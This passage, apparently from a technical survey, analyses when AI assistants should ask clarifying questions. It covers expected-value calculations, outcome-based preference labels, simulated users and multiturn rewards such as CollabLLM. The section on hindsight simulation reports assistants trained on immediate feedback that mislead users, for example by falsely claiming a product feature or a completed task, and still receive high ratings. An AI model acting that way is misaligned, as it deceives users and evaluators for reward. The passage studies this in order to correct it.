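With the standard figures, the left-hand side is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, well above the penalty of 0.1. Asking can't beat answering directly if the share of users who reply is smaller than the share who hold the likelier reading. The model also has to be reasonably good at the task. If *m* falls below one third, answering directly is better, because knowing what the user wants is of little use to a model that usually fails.

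Suppose that a wrong result also does damage worth 1. For example, the list might be used for a mailing, and customers who appear twice would receive two letters. The direct answer succeeds 54% of the time and does damage the other 46%, so its value falls to 0.08. The value of asking falls only to 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.1) − 0.1 = 0.62, because a user who leaves gets no list and suffers no damage.

| Figure changed, with the others held fixed | Asking loses, no damage | Asking loses, damage of 1 |
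|---|---|---|
| Users who hold the likelier reading | above 79% | above 90% |
| Users who reply | below 71% | below 23% |
| Cost of the extra turn | above 0.27 | above 0.64 |
| Cost of reading a hedged answer | below 0.19 | below 0.18 |

The first three rows compare asking with a direct answer, and the last compares it with a hedge that gives both versions. Damage greatly affects the first three comparisons but has almost no effect on the last, provided the unwanted version does no harm.

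Another common approach is for the assistant to ask until it reaches a fixed confidence threshold, say 80%. Such a threshold doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. In the example, 80% is about right when mistakes are harmless and too low when they do damage. Dong and colleagues make the same objection, and argue that the decision should depend on how ambiguous the request is, how bad a mistake would be, and how much effort the user would need to answer.

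### Hedging, assuming and looking up

A hedged answer is worth 0.9 minus a penalty for the effort of reading it, so it beats asking whenever that penalty is below 0.19. The penalty may well be that small for two short lists with clear labels, but it rises quickly with the number of open points. If the request also leaves open which row to keep and whether spelling variants count as the same name, there are three open points, and if each has two readings, a complete hedge needs eight lists.

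Stating an assumption means acting on one reading and saying so: "I removed only rows that match in every column. Tell me if you wanted one row per customer." Users who meant matching rows lose nothing. Of the 40% who meant something else, suppose a share *n* correct the assistant, at the usual cost of 0.1 for an extra turn. The value is then

$$0.54 + 0.4\,n\,(0.9 - 0.1) = 0.54 + 0.32\,n$$

This beats asking when *n* is above about 53%. The earlier calculations for the direct answer set *n* to zero, and a model that guesses silently pushes *n* towards zero. Few people would notice unprompted that some customers still appear twice in a list of 50,000.

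When a wrong assumption causes damage, whether asking is better depends on when users can correct it. If they can correct the list before the mailing goes out, and 90% of those affected do, proceeding on a stated assumption is worth 0.69, compared with 0.62 for asking. If they can correct it only after the letters have gone out, proceeding is worth 0.33, and still only 0.36 if every affected user corrects the list.

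Looking something up can make a question unnecessary. The model might learn from an earlier message or a note in the company's files that each customer should appear once. Suppose the delay from a search subtracts 0.02, the search shows which reading is right half the time, and the model asks when it doesn't. Searching first is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.71 − 0.02, or about 0.79, compared with 0.71 for asking immediately. With the same delay, even a search with an 11% chance of success is worth trying before asking.

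| Reply | Value, no damage | Value, damage of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer that nobody corrects | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Clarifying question | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Both versions, with a reading cost of 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Stated assumption, 90% of misread users correct it in time | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Stated assumption, 90% correct it after the damage | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Search, then a question if the search fails | 0.79 | 0.69 |

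A clarifying question can be much better than an answer that guesses what the user meant without saying so, but still worse than several other replies. A trainer who compares questions only with direct answers will therefore reward asking in too many cases.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested how much less an assistant should ask when the user can correct it later. Their method, REVOIR, estimates the value of asking and the value of acting, and includes the benefit of a later correction in the value of acting. They tried it on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model as the user. In one version of the test, the conversation ended at the assistant's first answer, and in the other, the user could correct that answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, only REVOIR used fewer clarifications, counting both its questions and the user's corrections, when corrections were possible. It needed between two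 and four, and its answers were about as good as without corrections.

REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction crudely, by setting it equal to the chance that its leading reading is wrong. This in effect assumes that users notice every misreading. For the customer list, that would mean *n* = 1 and a value of 0.86 for the stated assumption. The method will therefore act when it should ask in cases where users miss errors.

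### Conditions a trainer can check

Few trainers will have reliable figures for every request. They can still test the conditions behind them.

| Condition | A possible check |
|---|---|
| The readings lead to different results | Produce the result under each reading and compare |
| The user knows the answer and will give it | Measure how often users reply, and how often the reply settles the matter |
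| The model can use the reply | Supply the reply in advance and see whether the result improves |
| No file, search or earlier message holds the answer | Let the model look first and count how often it still needs to ask |
| A mistake is costly or hard to undo | Find out who would notice it, and whether that would be in time |

Asking can deserve reward even when a wrong guess would do no damage, as in the running example, where asking beats the direct answer. If one of the other conditions isn't met, there is usually no good reason to ask. With the customer list, the assistant can check the first condition itself by removing duplicates both ways. If the two lists are the same, the wording is still ambiguous, but the ambiguity doesn't affect the result.

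In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2023) separated deciding when to ask, choosing the question and using the reply. To test fairly whether models could use a reply, they gave GPT-3.5 every possible reading of each request and had it write both the questions and the users' replies. On factual questions, the reply raised GPT-3's accuracy from 51.8% to 61.8%. On ambiguous sentences to translate into French, where the model had to prefer one of two translations, the reply lowered the accuracy of the chat version of LLaMA-2 13B from 50.0% to 40.9%. Zhang and Choi attribute the drop to too little training in other languages. These models are old, but the result shows that a question isn't always worthwhile, even when the request is ambiguous and the user cooperates.

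The same experiments show how a test set can exaggerate the value of asking. When every reading of a factual question counted equally, clarification improved GPT-3's accuracy by 18.1 percentage points. When readings counted according to how people had originally interpreted the question, the improvement was 10.0 points. Three of the four LLaMA-2 models also improved more when readings counted equally. Many requests have an unlikely second reading, and a developer who writes one test case per reading gives it as much weight as the likely one. In the running example, an even split between readings would raise the advantage of asking from 0.17 to 0.26.

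Zhang and Choi also tried to predict which requests would benefit from a clarifying question. A model can be unsure because the request is ambiguous or because it lacks the knowledge to respond, and a clarifying question helps only with ambiguity. Their method, Intent-Sim, has the model write one clarifying question and sample ten replies that a user might give. It groups replies with the same meaning and computes the entropy across groups, which is zero when all ten replies agree and highest when all ten differ. High entropy suggests that the model gives substantial probability to several interpretations of the request.

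Intent-Sim worked best in four of six combinations of model and task, but it only weakly predicted which requests would benefit from clarification. It scored between 0.50 and 0.63 at separating these requests from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a system may ask about 10% of requests, choosing them at random should capture 10% of the gain from clarifying everything. Intent-Sim captured between 6% and 24%. A trainer who rewarded questions based on this signal alone would reward many useless ones.

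### Computing the value for language-model agents

Entropy also doesn't measure the stakes. A 60/40 split has the same entropy whether a mistake would spoil a draft or a mailing. Two methods from 2026 instead estimate the value of asking the question, using probabilities from a language model.

In Dong and colleagues' version, the model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, predicts how likely each answer is, and works out how well it could act after each answer. It then asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, or acts if no question has a positive value. Dong and colleagues tested this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

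REVOIR works similarly but handles open questions. For the factual questions, the model proposed five possible user intentions and scored how well each fitted the conversation. It then wrote five candidate clarifying questions, simulated how a user with each intention would reply to each one, and graded the answer it would give after that reply.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also built a version of REVOIR that tries to reduce uncertainty about the user as much as possible, whether or not the answer improves. In the running example, such a method might ask which department keeps the list and learn a lot about the user without changing any row. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B when the conversation ended at the first answer, with a language model scoring the answers from 0 to 1.

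| Method | Questions per conversation | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, tightest limit on message length | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, loosest limit | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Uncertainty reduction, loosest limit | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Model that saw the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

With 380 test cases, differences of one or two hundredths could be due to chance. The clearer result is that the later questions added little. Asking about two questions was associated with a gain of 0.042 over answering directly, though some of that may come from the rest of the method. Asking almost four more added only 0.016, so even a small penalty per question would outweigh the benefit of most of the later ones.

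On a household task, REVOIR satisfied more of a simulated user's hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, than two methods that asked more questions. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. REVOIR also beat a policy of always asking by about six points.

Both methods decide whether to ask while the assistant is running, and neither trains the model. A trainer could use the same estimate to label questions as worth asking or not, but neither experiment shows what a model would learn from such labels. Both methods also look only one question ahead. Suppose the user wants one row per customer, and the result is useful only if the model knows both how to identify a customer and which row to keep. A method that looks one question ahead would never ask the first question, because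 its answer has no value without the second.

### The assistance-game argument

Assistance games give a more general reason why an assistant should ask. In an assistance game, the user and the assistant share the same reward, but only the user knows the goal it depends on. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues write the shared reward as

$$R = G(s, \theta) - C(a^{\text{user}}, a^{\text{agent}})$$

where *G* measures how well the final state *s* meets the goal θ, and *C* is the cost to the user of reading, replying and receiving wrong actions. The formula has no bonus for questions. A question lowers the reward through *C* and can raise it only by improving the final state, so an assistant that maximises *R* has a reason to ask exactly when the rule above says it should. A separate grade for well-made questions, like the one in *SpeakRL*, lacks this property.

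In standard RLHF, the reward model is already fixed when the assistant trains against it. Nothing the user says later can change what the assistant is trying to maximise, so the assistant can't learn anything about its objective by asking. In an assistance game, the assistant is uncertain about the goal while it acts and can reduce that uncertainty by asking questions. *Assistance with Large Language Models* (Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2022) applies this idea to a language model that can ask a clarifying question before it responds. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues propose assistance games as an alternative to RLHF more broadly, partly because they expect these games to remove incentives for deception.

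The argument depends on the assistant being uncertain when it should be. Like a labeler, the assistant can be wrongly sure of what the user means. If it estimates that 95% of users mean matching rows, a direct answer has an expected value of 0.855, and it won't ask, even though it shares the user's goal. The trainer therefore also has to teach it how often people mean each thing.

The argument also describes an ideal assistant. A neural network trained on some reward might not reason about its own uncertainty, and may instead learn to ask a question whenever it sees certain phrasings. Finding the exact best policy is infeasible for ordinary conversation. Laidlaw and colleagues name two obstacles to larger assistance games: solving the decision problem under uncertainty and modelling human users accurately. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for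 Assistance Games*, present the first learning algorithms with proven efficiency for a repeated game in which the assistant observes only the human's actions. The framework is therefore a good guide to what a reward should contain, but it has so far been less helpful for training a chat model on that reward.

### Unknown figures and subjective requests

One objection is that nobody knows these costs and probabilities. Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because it needs no tuned threshold, but they still had to set a cost per question and decide that a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal. REVOIR lets users state how many words they are willing to read and write, but it doesn't penalise messages within that limit, even short interruptions that irritate the user.

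Rough figures are often good enough, because a wrong choice near the threshold loses little. If 80% of users hold the likelier reading, a direct answer is worth 0.72 and asking is worth 0.71, so choosing wrongly loses only 0.01. When the stakes are high, failing to ask can lose much more than asking needlessly. If a wrong answer does damage of 1, failing to ask loses 0.54 when users split 60/40 between two readings, while asking needlessly loses 0.09 when 95% hold the same reading. A trainer who is unsure of the figures should therefore lean towards asking where mistakes do lasting damage.

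Some of the figures can be measured. Zhang and Choi consider the true distribution of meanings for each request intractable to collect, partly because it varies with time, place and person. They approximated it with the answers annotators gave before anyone had pointed out the ambiguity. A developer could similarly show a request to several people and record how each reads it. Reply rates are harder to get from an assistant's own logs, because a model that rarely asks questions gives users few chances to reply.

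Averages also hide differences between users. Suppose half of them always reply and the other half reply 50% of the time. Asking everyone is worth 0.8 with the first half and 0.35 with the second, an average of 0.575, which narrowly beats answering everyone directly. Asking only the users who always reply and answering the rest is worth 0.67. The model can tell the two groups apart only if the conversation contains a signal, such as an instruction not to interrupt or an earlier question that the user ignored. If the training data lacks such signals, the model can learn only what works best on average.

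Subjective requests are harder because there may be no correct result to measure against. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, study descriptions such as "originality" in an essay, which could refer to the ideas, the style or the structure. They point out that there is no ground truth for validating a clarification, and that a description may be ambiguous to one person but clear to another. Users may also not know what they mean until they see how a system applies their words.

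The rule still works without a reference answer if the user judges the result instead. It works less well when the question changes what the user wants. The value of information assumes that the reply reveals a fixed θ, but a user asked whether originality means ideas or style may settle on one only because the assistant offered it. Holter and colleagues warn that too much guidance can steer users in this way. A developer can partly check for this by showing users unlabelled results produced with and without the clarification and seeing which they keep. If users don't prefer the clarified result, the question doesn't deserve a reward, even if they were happy to answer it.

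## Collecting preferences after the user has replied

Single-turn labels leave out the user's reply and what the model does with it. An outcome label is a preference between two assistant responses, given after the labeller has seen what each led to. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that single-turn labelling is why assistants seldom ask clarifying questions. They tested outcome labels, which they called double-turn preferences, on factual questions.

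### From candidate replies to preference pairs

In one example from their poster, Zhang and colleagues compare four possible replies to the request "Who is the highest paid football player?" Two of the three hypothetical users mean soccer, and the third means American football.

| Reply | Users satisfied by the reply alone | Users satisfied by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Names a soccer player | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
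| Names an American football player | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Asks which sport | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Asks which time period | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The answer naming the soccer player is preferred under single-turn labels, but the question about the sport is preferred under outcome labels. Asking about the time period doesn't help the third user, because the model still answers about soccer afterwards. Outcome labels can therefore be used to distinguish useful questions from useless ones, as well as questions from answers.

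Zhang and colleagues produced labels of this kind without people, in six steps:

1. A model writes six clarifying questions for a request. If the model in training may also answer directly, one direct answer joins them.
2. For each correct answer that human annotators have recorded for the request, the system creates one simulated user who wants that answer.
3. Each simulated user replies to each question.
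4. A second model reads the request, the question and the reply, and gives a final answer.
5. Each question scores the share of simulated users who end up with the answer they want. The direct answer scores the share for whom it is right immediately.
6. In each pair of candidates, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred reply. A tie between a question and the direct answer goes to the direct answer.

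With *k* simulated users, the score of a question *q* is

$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i = y_i\big]$$

where *y*<sub>i</sub> is the answer that user *i* wants, *ŷ*<sub>i</sub> is the final answer that user receives, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. DPO then trains on the pairs as it would on single-turn labels. The algorithm needs no change, because the label already contains the information about later turns.

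If we count users who leave as not served, the question would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the customer list, and the direct answer would score 0.54.

### Results on factual questions

Zhang and colleagues trained three base models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, each with seven or eight billion parameters. They tested them on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real search queries for which annotators recorded an answer under each interpretation they found. Of these, 788 had one answer and 1,172 were ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 answers each. They scored the models by answer F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the model found. When a model asked a clarifying question, its answer to the user's reply counted only if it was correct for that user.

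The models first learned to ask clarifying questions from examples that GPT-4 wrote. Three versions of each model were then trained with DPO on the same candidate questions, ranked differently for each version. The first ranking came from Starling, a reward model trained on more than 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The second used the probability that the answering model gave to the right answers after the user replied. The third used the outcome score above.

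| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, supervised training only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by the reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by probability of the right answers | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
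| Asks or answers, trained on outcome labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Ranking by outcome beat ranking by the reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Ranking by probability also looked past the reply, but with Llama 2 it did slightly worse than the reward model. The scores for asking come from two models, one that asks and one that answers. When Zhang and colleagues merged them into one, the outcome-trained scores fell to 28.7, 34.6 and 31.4, so a developer training one assistant should expect a smaller gain.

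The model that could ask or answer learned little about when to ask. With Llama 2, it answered 44% of the questions directly and scored 24.3, against 23.4 for choosing at random at the same rate. With the other two models, the gap was at most one point. It was somewhat better at answering directly when a question was unambiguous and its answer would be right (61.9% accuracy, against 55.4% for random choice).

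A rough calculation suggests that combining the two jobs also lowered the score. Choosing at random between the best Llama 2 questioner and the direct-answer model, at the same rate as the combined model, would score about 0.56 × 32.8 + 0.44 × 21.1 = 27.7. The combined model scored 3.4 points less, so it probably asked worse questions, gave worse answers, or both.

### Where the gain comes from

The comparison with Starling is good evidence that this reward model is poor at choosing which of several questions to ask. It doesn't show that single-turn labels favour answers over questions, because every pair in the comparison contained two questions. Training an ask-or-answer model on single-turn labels would have tested this, but the experiment didn't include one. The outcome ranking also used the recorded correct answers, which the reward model didn't have, so some of the ranking's advantage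 may come from checking the answers rather than from looking ahead.

The simulated users also knew the correct answers, unlike a real person who asks a factual question. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer word for word, but a reply can hint at an answer without quoting it. When a simulated user asked who won the 2014 Nobel Peace Prize, the model asked which individual or organisation had won. The user replied "The individuals who won", and the model then named both winners, while the direct-answer model had named only one. Another user asked for a film's release date. The model asked whether they meant the 2013 or the 2022 version, and the user's choice of 2013 gave away most of the answer.

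Outcome labels raised scores about as much on unambiguous questions as on ambiguous ones. With Llama 2, the gain over supervised training was 7.3 points on unambiguous questions and 6.6 on ambiguous ones, and with the other two models the gains were almost equal. If the labels mainly taught the models to resolve ambiguity, they should have helped most on ambiguous questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. Hints would produce the same pattern, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

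Hints matter even more during training, because outcome labels then reward questions that draw out hints. A developer can prevent much of this by giving the simulated user the intended meaning of the request instead of the answer. For the customer list, the developer would tell the simulated user that the request means one row per customer, but would not show it the finished list.

The number of simulated users also affects the labels. Only about 10% of the questions in the training data had more than one recorded answer, so most requests had a single simulated user. With one simulated user for the customer list, the question would succeed where the direct answer failed in 37% of comparisons, the reverse would happen in 10%, and the rest would be ties. Because ties go to the direct answer, it would be labelled as better 63% of the time, even though asking is better on average. With ten simulated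 users per request, the question would be labelled as better about 86% of the time.

Creating one user per recorded answer also gives rare interpretations the same weight as common ones. Zhang and Choi found that this exaggerates the benefit of asking.

The tie rule discourages useless questions but does not penalise the extra turn. If 85% of users meant matching rows, the question would serve 81% of users and the direct answer 76.5%, so the question would win the comparison. Subtracting the 0.1 penalty for the extra turn before ranking would lower the question's score from 0.81 to 0.71, below the direct answer's 0.765, so the better choice would win.

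Finally, an outcome label depends on the final answer as well as on the question. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, fine-tuned two small models on conversations about financial tables. After training, the models asked on about 70% of ambiguous turns, up from almost none. When they asked, the final answer was right only 28% of the time for Llama 3 and 18% for Qwen2.5. Sometimes when the answer was wrong, the model had asked the wrong question, but in other cases it probably asked well and then misused the reply.

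A low label is partly fair in such cases, but it goes out of date once the model gets better at answering, so a developer should generate new outcomes after each round of training.

### Letting annotators continue the conversation

Zhang and colleagues describe the procedure for human annotators but tested it only with simulated users. An annotator would read the request, reply to each candidate question and compare the final results. The replies would then come from real people, and using several annotators could show how common each interpretation of the request is.

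Annotators should write down how they interpret the request before they see any candidate responses, so that a confident answer can't sway their interpretation. Asking them to confirm their choices afterwards would be a weak check. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which people failed to notice 91% of the cases where their stated preference had been secretly reversed.

Answering a clarifying question can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment, and half of them answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation. That half spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. They accepted such errors more often in a part of the decision that a question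 had covered.

These participants were users deciding whether to accept advice. Annotators comparing several results might look more closely, but if they don't, they will overrate conversations that contain questions. Someone who took no part in the conversation could instead check each result against the reading the annotator wrote down.

### Simulating the continuation

A developer can also simulate what happens next and show it to the evaluator, who may be a person or a language model. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this hindsight simulation in *RLHS*. They studied advice on shopping, restaurants and courses rather than clarifying questions, but the labelling problem is similar. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, the customer will be satisfied with the advice until the television arrives and they discover the error.

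Liang and colleagues distinguish the value that an evaluator foresees from the value seen in hindsight:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b^{H}}\big[EU(s)\big] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^{W}}\big[EU(s)\big]$$

Here *s* is the state of the world after the conversation, including which features the television really has, and *EU*(*s*) is the user's expected utility from then on. In the first formula, *s* comes from the evaluator's beliefs, *b*<sup>H</sup>, which the assistant can influence by what it writes. In the second, it comes from a world model, *P*<sup>W</sup>, which predicts outcomes without taking the conversation as input. Its predictions can be wrong, but the assistant can't change them by sounding confident.

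An annotator might likewise believe an assistant that says it removed every duplicate from the customer list. The annotator would see that this was false if a simulated mailing sent some customers two letters.

To test this, Liang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B play the customer, simulate the outcomes and choose between pairs of conversations. They collected 10,000 training preferences for each kind of advice. In the shopping test, utility was −1 for a purchase that failed the customer's requirement, 0 for no purchase, and 1 for the cheapest suitable item. Llama-2-7B, trained with PPO, averaged −0.71 when the preferences were given straight after the conversation and +0.18 when they were given after the simulated outcome. When the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself, utility still reached +0.12.

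They then had 200 people shop with two versions of Llama-3-8B trained in these two ways.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely differ, although one model served people much worse. This supports outcome labels more directly than the results on factual questions do, because people rather than a simulator used the final model.

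A simulation can only correct errors that appear in it. In one shopping conversation, the model trained with hindsight recommended a $950 dishwasher and left out a suitable one at $770. The simulated outcome covered only the item the customer bought, so the label didn't penalise the omission. For the same reason, a simulation of the customer list has to continue after the user receives the file.

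The simulated evaluator also needs checking against people. Liang and colleagues found that the majority choice of 30 participants matched the language model's choice in all ten scenarios. Ten scenarios is a small sample, since an evaluator that matched the majority only three quarters of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching all ten.

Errors in simulated conversations can also affect some training methods more than others. *TO-GATE* (2025) reports that ordinary DPO on simulated questions and replies did worse than supervised training on good conversations alone, and attributes this to noise in the simulations. Zhang and colleagues found that DPO did better, so a developer should try both.

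### Training annotators to judge consequences

Another option is to keep the single-turn format and train annotators to judge where each reply is likely to lead. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people already judge unfinished work by how they expect it to continue. If so, the training mainly needs to make those expectations more accurate.

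*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues) tested whether people can learn to judge in a chosen way. Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move subtracted a point, each coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. The researchers tried to make preferences follow either partial return (here, the points gained along the path) or regret.

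Training on either rule worked when people then judged the same game, with ten people in each group. In a new game, people trained on partial return still followed their rule more closely than an untrained group did, but people trained on regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out. They also note that the untrained group already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

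Changing only the wording had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted people significantly towards partial return, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" shifted them slightly towards regret. The shift towards regret could be due to chance, with nine people in each group. A clarifying question gets no credit under partial return, so careless wording may bias labelers against questions more easily than careful wording can correct that bias.

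In a version of the game with chance events, asking people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved their choices significantly towards the regret rule, although the researchers had designed the question to encourage a different rule. Similar wording might suit conversations, where the user's reply is also uncertain, but the experiments covered only grid games.

Participants in the grid experiments had learned the rules and the points, but annotators of conversations have to guess about the users. A developer who has measured the 60/40 split and the 90% reply rate can show annotators both figures beside the request. In one of the grid experiments, with about 40 people in each group, showing the regret for each path brought people's preferences closer to regret.

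### Comparing cost and error

The table compares the procedures for one request with six candidate questions and one direct answer.

| Procedure | Human work | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators continue the conversation | Each writes six replies and checks seven results | Less careful checking after a question; paid annotators reply more reliably than users |
| Simulated continuation | None, or seven results to check | Hints from the simulated user; consequences that the simulation omits |
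| Annotators judge likely consequences | Each ranks seven replies | Wrong guesses about users; fatigue; influence from confident wording |

Liang and colleagues paid participants $1.10 for a session of about five minutes, in which they made one purchase or compared two assistants. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons per task, including those for validation. At the same rate, one human label for each comparison would cost $12,100, and five would cost $60,500. Generating the dataset with language models took more than two days, and running the judge required four graphics processors. This is far cheaper, and a developer can repeat it whenever the model changes.

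Simulated continuations are therefore the practical choice for most of the data, as long as each request has several simulated users who know what the request means but not the answer, and the score includes a penalty for the extra turn. Training annotators to judge consequences is more useful for requests that are hard to simulate well, such as those that depend on personal taste.

Human continuations are most valuable for checking the simulated labels. If annotators continue 300 of the same conversations and agree with the simulated labels 90% of the time, the sampling error is about 3.4 percentage points either way. The developer should measure agreement separately for pairs that compare a question with a direct answer, since those teach the model whether to ask, while pairs of questions teach it what to ask. If the annotators also record a preference before the conversation continues,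 the developer can measure how often single-turn labels penalise a question that turns out to be useful.

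## Choosing how many later turns the reward counts

The outcome labels that Zhang, Knox and Choi used count one later turn. A developer who simulates conversations can count no later turns, a few, or all of them. That choice alone can determine whether training encourages the model to ask or to guess.

### The running example at different horizons

If the reward counts no later turns (a horizon of zero), asking the user which duplicates they mean scores −0.1, while answering directly scores 0.54 on average. A horizon of one also counts the list that follows the user's reply, which raises the score for asking to 0.81 − 0.1 = 0.71. Answering directly still averages 0.54, so asking now scores higher.

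*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) uses a reward that covers the whole conversation and subtracts a fixed amount for each question. Such a reward favours asking in the same cases as the value-of-information rule does.

A discount factor can undo this. With a horizon of one, asking beats the direct answer only if

$$-0.1 + 0.81\,\gamma > 0.54 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma > \frac{0.64}{0.81} \approx 0.79$$

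At γ = 0.9, asking scores 0.63, which is still higher than the score for not asking. At γ = 0.7, asking scores 0.47, which is lower, even though every rollout includes the improved list.

The penalty for the extra turn already accounts for the delay, and without it the threshold would fall to about 0.67. Losing users has the same effect as discounting the later reward. If 10% of users leave after a question, only 90% of that reward is received, as with γ = 0.9.

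A developer can therefore put impatience into the simulated users and leave γ at 1. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) did something similar for image generation in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They removed details from full image descriptions and trained Qwen3-8B to recover them by asking simulated users, some of whom stopped answering early. The assistant didn't know how patient each user was. The reward was the share of the removed details that the assistant's final description included, so it covered the whole conversation. In a preregistered study with 76 people, the trained assistant helped them match reference images more closely than the untrained one did, with fewer questions and in less time.

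### When one question is not enough

In the earlier case, every user wants one row per customer, but the request doesn't say how to identify a customer or which row to keep. On each point, 60% of users want the more likely option, whatever they want on the other, and a list that gets either point wrong is useless. Answering at once now succeeds only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 32% of the time. The table gives the score of the model's first reply under three horizons, with the other figures unchanged.

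| What the model does | Horizon 0 | Horizon 1 | Horizon 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Asks one question, then guesses the other point | −0.10 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Asks both questions, then answers | −0.10 | −0.19 | 0.54 |

Asking both questions is the best policy, but it has the lowest score in the column for a horizon of one. Asking once and then guessing scores 0.39, which would encourage a single question if the model kept guessing after the user's answer. But only one point is still open by then, and the model learns to ask about it because asking scores 0.71 and guessing scores 0.54. The first question is then followed by another question instead of a list, so its score drops to −0.19 and training pushes the model back to guessing both points at once.

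How often this matters depends on how many questions real requests need. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) studied shopping conversations in which a user refers to an item, such as a jacket, that may be one of several in view. The assistant can ask about attributes such as brand, price or position. For each conversation, they computed how many questions an efficient questioner would need to identify the item.

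Of 2,483 test conversations, 1,701 needed no question, 550 needed one, 184 needed two and 33 needed three. A horizon of one would therefore be long enough to get a fully informed answer in 70% of the 782 ambiguous conversations, a horizon of two in 94% and a horizon of three in 98%. These figures are optimistic because the efficient questioner already knew which item the user meant and could pick the attribute that best separated it from the rest. Developers can still make the same count for their own requests to find a minimum horizon.

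A learned estimate of future reward can replace some of the simulated turns. In the example with two open points, the conversation is worth 0.71 once the user has answered the first question. A model that knew this could score the first question as 0.9 × 0.71 − 0.1 = 0.54 after simulating only one reply. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's own method trains on the average of such an estimate and the return it actually observed:

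$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r + \bar{V}(s')\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,G$$

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *V̄*(*s*′) is the estimated value of the next state, and *G* is the observed return to the end of the conversation. Including *G* limits the harm from a bad estimate. Khebour and Krishnaswamy report that their method chose the best number of questions more consistently than two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. But the method also tracks which items the replies have ruled out, and this may explain part of the improvement.

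### CollabLLM's forward-looking reward

CollabLLM is the best-known attempt to train a chat model on rewards from later turns. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, score each reply by the conversations it is likely to lead to. Their multiturn-aware reward (MR) for the model's reply *m*<sub>j</sub> at turn *j* is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j \mid t^h_j, g) = \mathbb{E}_{\,t^f_j \sim P(\cdot \mid t_{1:j})}\Big[R^{*}\big(t_{1:j} \cup t^f_j \mid g\big)\Big]$$

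where *g* is the user's goal, *t*<sup>h</sup><sub>j</sub> is the conversation up to the user's latest message, *t*<sub>1:j</sub> is the conversation including the reply, and *t*<sup>f</sup><sub>j</sub> is a possible continuation. The formula averages the score of the whole conversation, *R*\*, over the continuations that might follow. That score has three parts:

$$R^{*}(t \mid g) \approx S\big(\mathrm{Extract}(t),\, y_g\big) - \min\big[\lambda \cdot \mathrm{TokenCount}(t),\, 1\big] + R_{\mathrm{LLM}}(t)$$

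The first part compares the final solution from the conversation with a reference solution *y*<sub>g</sub>. The second subtracts a penalty, capped at 1, based on the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the user has to read and write. The third is a language model's rating from 0 to 1, mainly of how interactive the assistant was.

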